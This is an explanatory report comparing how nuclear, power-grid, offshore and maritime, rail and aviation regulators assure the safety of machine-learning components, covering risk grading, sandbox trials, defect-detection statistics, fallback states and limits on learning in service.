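The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in Britain, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) license nuclear plants and review operators' evidence that the plants are safe. The three regulators' joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), sorts uses of AI into four regions by how serious a failure would be and how autonomously the AI acts.

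| Region | What the AI does | Effect of a failure | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informs or advises people | Little or none | Fewest restrictions |
| 2 | Acts with little or no human involvement | Little or none | Keep the model maintained and control changes to it |
| 3 | Informs or advises people | Could seriously affect safety | Check outputs thoroughly before anyone acts on them |
| 4 | Acts with little or no human involvement | Could seriously affect safety | The AI must work properly, or more robust systems must make up for its failures |

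A learned heater controller that acts every ten seconds would belong in region 2 or 4, because nobody can check its commands in time. The choice between the two depends on what harm overheating could cause. NAMAC, the system that advises reactor operators, seems to belong in region 3, but it would move towards region 4 if the operators had only seconds to check its advice.

Even a minor use can affect safety indirectly. The three regulators give the example of an AI that analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine might then trip more often, and each trip could shut down the reactor. The protection system would then have to act more often than its designers expected.

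The regulators say that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. That is slightly too strong, since failure-free testing does put an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit would be far too high for a reactor's protection system. The regulators therefore expect operators to get most of their confidence from the design around the AI. If conventional equipment restricts the AI's output to a range of safe values, an unexpected failure can do little harm. The regulators add that for some uses, the consequences of failure would be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify.

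The joint paper sets no requirements, and approval by one of the three regulators doesn't bind the others.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a research report for ONR, also considers whether a failure would be detected. It rates the risk from a component that could seriously affect a safety function as medium if conventional monitors can detect its failures and high if they can't. At the vessel, the temperature would soon reveal a controller stuck at full power, but an estimator that reads 3 °C too low would be harder to catch because its figures would look reasonable.

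Adelard recommends starting with uses that have almost no effect on safety, such as predicting maintenance, and then moving to components that hard limits can contain, such as a learned trip with a conventional system or an operator as backup. Such a trip would still need some assurance, because every false alarm would shut the plant down. Adelard judges that the British industry is early in the first of three phases. The first low-integrity systems would be accepted in the second phase, and critical ones only in the third, which could take three to ten years.

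### What the British trials tested

ONR has tested its approach in "regulatory sandboxes", in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone applies for approval. ONR's *End of project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023) describes a first trial on a robot working inside a glovebox (a sealed box for handling hazardous material) and the use of AI in arguments about structural integrity. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a more detailed trial that ended in March 2026. Four companies supplied real proposals, and the participants drafted parts of a mock safety case around three claims: that the requirements were good enough, that the system met them at the start, and that it would continue to meet them.

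Under one proposal, an AI would examine radiographs of welds, clear the good ones and flag those showing unacceptable defects for a human radiographer, who would check the cleared images only occasionally. The target is the current industry standard of finding at least 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence.

A developer can support that claim if the system finds all 29 defects in a representative sample, because a system that finds exactly 90% of defects would do so less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If the system misses one, the test needs 46 defects in total. Even these numbers can be hard to reach because well-made welds have few defects. A developer who wants the same confidence for each type of defect needs 29 of each. ONR suggests considering artificial images or data from other uses.

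The developers trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so the tests can't show how often the system would flag a sound weld. If the radiographer's occasional check covers 5% of the cleared images, about 95% of the missed defects will stay missed, so the check is useful mainly for detecting a rise in the miss rate.

Another proposal was to use an AI to visually identify certain items of nuclear waste, which people now do by hand. The AI currently detects about 80% of these items. The manual process combines inspection with a gamma radiation check and sends no items to the wrong category, and the companies want to maintain that standard. In the new design, a conventional gamma detector checks the items the AI has identified. If the detector measures only those items, it will catch false alarms but not the roughly 20% of items that the AI misses.

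ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with British regulation. However, it says the report's conclusions are not a formal regulatory position, and approval would depend on the detailed design. Both trials are also weak evidence about learned control of a reactor. The models in the 2026 trial analyse images, do a single task and stop learning before use. ONR says there are few examples of AI in operation at nuclear plants anywhere, particularly in support of safety functions. It also cites research that found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences, although many uses were possible with a conventional system around the AI.

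### American and international reviews

The NRC examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides for a report published in October 2024. In November 2026 it still described them as generally sufficient for AI, with some areas where more guidance could help. (Since an executive order in September 2026, the NRC has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website.)

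The report found possible gaps in 71 guides. Some arise because the guides were written for work done by people. For example, according to Nuclear Engineering International, guidance on keeping control rooms fit for people might need to focus on protecting equipment if a plant ran by itself. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists recommendations for new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events and fail-safe design. The NRC's working group preferred new guidance to new regulations and ranked making no changes among the least attractive options.

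*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock review that two American national laboratories held to find out what a real one would involve. Argonne National Laboratory submitted a program, and Sandia National Laboratories reviewed it. The program monitors equipment that purifies liquid sodium, which cools some advanced reactors. It compares measurements with a physics-based model of the equipment and calculates which faults would best explain any difference.

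The reviewers proposed first grading an application from 1 to 4 on matters such as performance and transparency, to check whether it is ready. Their detailed questions were much like those asked when validating a twin. They asked how the developers had divided their data, how accuracy varied with each input, what happened when a sensor failed, and what would trigger recalibration. One lesson was that reviewers should pay close attention to how the program will be used, because developers may neglect this during research. Vilim and colleagues also want future reviews to derive the required accuracy from its effect on safety. For the vessel, that would mean working back from the damage temperature of 110 °C instead of accepting whatever error the model achieves.

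An international group organised by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency reached similar conclusions about AI that looks for anomalies in live reactor data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the group discussed using such a system to justify running a plant closer to its limits. Participants insisted on keeping diverse and redundant barriers, and suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physical models. They did not consider explainability sufficient for uses with serious consequences.

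Canada's latest work covers new technologies more generally. Baskey and Moss (2026), of the CNSC, describe a method for ranking 30 of them so that the regulator can decide which to prepare for.

### Power grids

Operators cannot make a power grid safe by switching it off, because losing the supply is itself an accident. Hospitals, water pumps and traffic signals depend on electricity. After a complete blackout, operators have to restart power stations and reconnect the network piece by piece, which can take days.

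Generation also has to match demand from moment to moment. When a power station fails, the rotating generators that remain give up some of their energy and slow down, so the frequency of the supply falls. Just after the failure it changes at a rate of

df/dt = f₀ ΔP / (2H)

where f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the surplus of generation over demand, as a fraction of the capacity of the running generators. H, in seconds, measures how much energy their rotation stores. Suppose a 60 Hz grid with an H of 4 seconds loses 2% of its generation. The frequency then falls by 0.15 Hz per second. If automatic equipment starts to disconnect customers at 59.3 Hz, the grid will reach that point in less than five seconds unless other generators respond. A sudden fall in demand has the opposite effect and pushes the frequency up.

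ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) describes an alert from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) about large computing sites. NERC had seen large customers cut their demand, and power oscillate, within seconds, leaving little or no room for a real-time response. The alert was about the customers' equipment, not learned control, but an operator's approval would be of little use as a safeguard at that speed.

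NERC writes mandatory reliability standards for North America, and regional bodies such as ReliabilityFirst check that companies follow them. No one in this system approves individual forecasting models or control algorithms. A commentary on Energy Central, an industry website, points out that almost all of NERC's cybersecurity standards predate generative AI and neither allow nor forbid AI. A utility that uses AI must still meet every standard that applies to the equipment the AI affects.

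Grid operators mostly describe machine learning as a source of advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, says machine learning can give control-room staff recommendations and help them decide faster. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, by an international group of power engineers, lists forecasting, maintenance planning and decision support as uses. CIGRE is a technical association and can't set rules. In the European Union, the binding requirements come from grid operation rules and, for learned safety components in electricity supply, from the AI Act starting in December 2027.

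Grid operators in Europe and North America already have to keep the network able to survive the loss of any one major line or generator, and this rule provides a useful check on advice from learned programs. If a program recommends disconnecting a line to relieve congestion, the operator can simulate the loss of each remaining line before acting. The check requires an accurate model of the grid, but no knowledge of how the program reached its recommendation.

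The fallback is therefore equipment that is already running. Governors automatically adjust the generators' power output, and protective relays disconnect damaged lines in a fraction of a second. If these aren't enough, automatic equipment cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied. A learned component that sets targets every few minutes can fail without disabling any of this equipment, much as the vessel's PLC keeps working when the learned controller stops.

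### Oil, gas and ships

An offshore platform in British waters may not operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. Shutdown systems on platforms generally follow the same standards as those in chemical plants, so a learned controller would normally work alongside an independent shutdown system. A ship needs approval from the country where it is registered, which usually relies on a classification society such as DNV for technical checks.

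DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, is a voluntary recommended practice that DNV published in 2023 for use in any industry. Users build an argument like the one in a safety case, starting from claims about the whole system that matter to the people affected. Assurance continues after the system enters service. DNV issued it alongside practices for sensors, data quality, simulation models and digital twins, because a claim about an AI often depends on all of these.

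Suppose a ship's owner claims that its learned collision-avoidance camera system can detect a small boat in rain in time for the ship to turn. Evidence might come from recorded voyages, sea trials and simulated encounters, provided the simulator reproduces rain and camera faults realistically. DNV's practice gives a supplier and a buyer a common way to set out such an argument, but it does not replace approval of the ship.

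The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships, whether or not they use machine learning. In 2025 it planned to have a voluntary code in May 2026 and a binding one in force from January 2032, with time in between to learn from experience. Under the 2025 draft, every ship must have a human master, who may be ashore if the technology allows it but must have the means to intervene.

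The draft also requires designers to define the conditions in which the ship can operate autonomously and the fallback states it can enter when those conditions no longer hold. A ship may need several fallback states. Stopping the engine is reasonable in open water on a calm day, but a drifting ship near rocks or in a busy channel endangers itself and others. In those places, the ship may need to hold its position, anchor or hand control to a crew on shore. A large loaded tanker can travel several kilometres before it stops, so the decision to enter a fallback state has to come early.

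### Railways

In the EU, a railway authority has to authorise a new type of train, and when a company makes a significant change, an independent body assesses its risk analysis. A failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths generally has to occur less than once in a billion operating hours.

For many years, railway software developers followed EN 50128, a European standard similar to the software part of IEC 61508. A table in EN 50128 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 1 to SIL 4. This recommendation covers only that technique, not all AI on a train, but the standard doesn't explain how a neural network could be approved. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and still emphasizes specified and traceable software.

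Many metros already run without drivers or machine learning, because walls and platform doors keep people off the track. On an ordinary regional line, a person or a system has to watch for people, cars and fallen trees. A train at 160 kilometres per hour that brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared needs about 1.2 kilometres to stop. A person that far away occupies only a few pixels in many camera images, which is why developers turn to machine learning.

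The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, ran from 2022 to 2024 and worked out how to argue that a driverless regional train with learned obstacle detection could be safe. Its researchers defined the conditions in which the train would run, confined machine learning to perception, and used established railway methods to assure the safety of the other functions. They listed known weaknesses of AI, such as unreliable results on unfamiliar images or gaps in the training data. For each weakness, developers would set a testable requirement and show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

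That makes the argument easier to review, since an assessor can challenge each item, but the argument depends on the list being complete. The project produced methods and a sample argument, but no authority approved a driverless train based on it.

A train has a better fallback than a ship or an aircraft because it can stop on its track while signalling keeps other trains away. But braking doesn't help if the detector misses the obstacle. Stopping isn't always safe either, since a train on fire in a tunnel should usually try to leave the tunnel.

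### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs and sets rules for air traffic management. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning grades AI by the role left to people. The last column applies the grades to the heated vessel.

| Level | Role of the AI | At the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps people perceive or analyse information | Highlights an unusual temperature curve |
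| 1B | Helps people decide | Recommends a target temperature |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a person's direction and supervision | Sets the heater while an operator watches |
| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal and adapts to them | Plans a batch together with the operator |
| 3A | Acts independently, with people stepping in when alerted | Runs alone and calls an operator when it has a problem |
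| 3B | Acts without human supervision | Runs with no operator |

EASA scales its demands to both the level and the severity of a possible failure, because a Level 1 display that misleads a pilot about altitude could do more harm than a Level 3 program that adjusts cabin lighting. For large airliners, the limit is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

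EASA's "learning assurance" is meant to give the confidence in a trained model that traceable requirements give in conventional software. Its steps run from defining the operating conditions to verifying the model again on the aircraft's computer. They are close to those of AMLAS, the York method, but EASA states them as objectives that an applicant has to meet. Developers also have to check that training gives stable results and estimate how well the model will perform on new data.

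In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this work into detailed specifications and guidance. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and models trained by supervised or unsupervised learning. It leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it would not yet cover a controller trained by trial and error in a twin. It also requires models to finish learning before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn.

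The agents in the UK airspace twin instruct only simulated aircraft, so they don't need approval for operational use. If they advised real controllers, they would probably be Level 1B under EASA's scheme, although Britain has its own regulator and isn't bound by that scheme.

### Why the sectors differ

The table compares what each sector expects. Only some of the entries are binding rules, and several come from trials, drafts or voluntary guidance.

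| Sector | Fallback | Learning in service | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Conventional protection and other independent barriers | Joint paper warns that changes can make earlier tests obsolete; the 2026 British trial used fixed models | Regulator reviews the operator's case |
| Power grids | Automatic controls, relays and operators already in place | NERC's cybersecurity standards don't address it | Auditors check companies against standards, not individual models |
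| Oil, gas and ships | Independent shutdown offshore; defined fallback states for autonomous ships | DNV expects assurance to continue after deployment | Regulator, or flag state with a classification society |
| Rail | Conventional signalling and brakes | Each new version needs fresh evidence | Independent assessor and railway authority |
| Aviation | Crew or backup systems, depending on the severity of a failure | Outside EASA's present scope | EASA or another aviation authority |

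The time available to react explains much of the difference in fallbacks. A shore-based master may have several minutes to take over a ship in open water, so the IMO can reasonably rely on a person as the fallback. A power grid can change dangerously in five seconds, so the first response has to be automatic.

A fallback is simpler when the equipment has a safe state. Brakes can stop a train, but an aircraft needs another system that can fly it to a runway. A reactor is an intermediate case. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the cooling has to keep working because radioactive decay continues to produce heat. This heat is at first about 6% of full power, or 180 megawatts for a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts.

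Whether a model should be allowed to keep learning in service depends mostly on the worst accident it could cause. Where one failure could kill hundreds of people, testing can't confirm the permitted failure rate, so confidence has to come from examining a particular design. A model that changes in service is no longer the design that was examined. EASA's insistence on fixed models is therefore sensible for aircraft, but it would be excessive for a program that forecasts pump wear.

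Power grids don't fit this pattern well. A blackout can affect tens of millions of people, yet grid regulators examine individual algorithms less than the other regulators do. The reason is partly historical. Reliability standards hold companies responsible for how the grid performs and let them choose their own software. This works while learned components forecast and advise, and conventional controls run beneath them. NERC's standards don't require an independent review, but a grid company that let a learned program switch lines by itself would have good reason to commission one, as a railway would have to.
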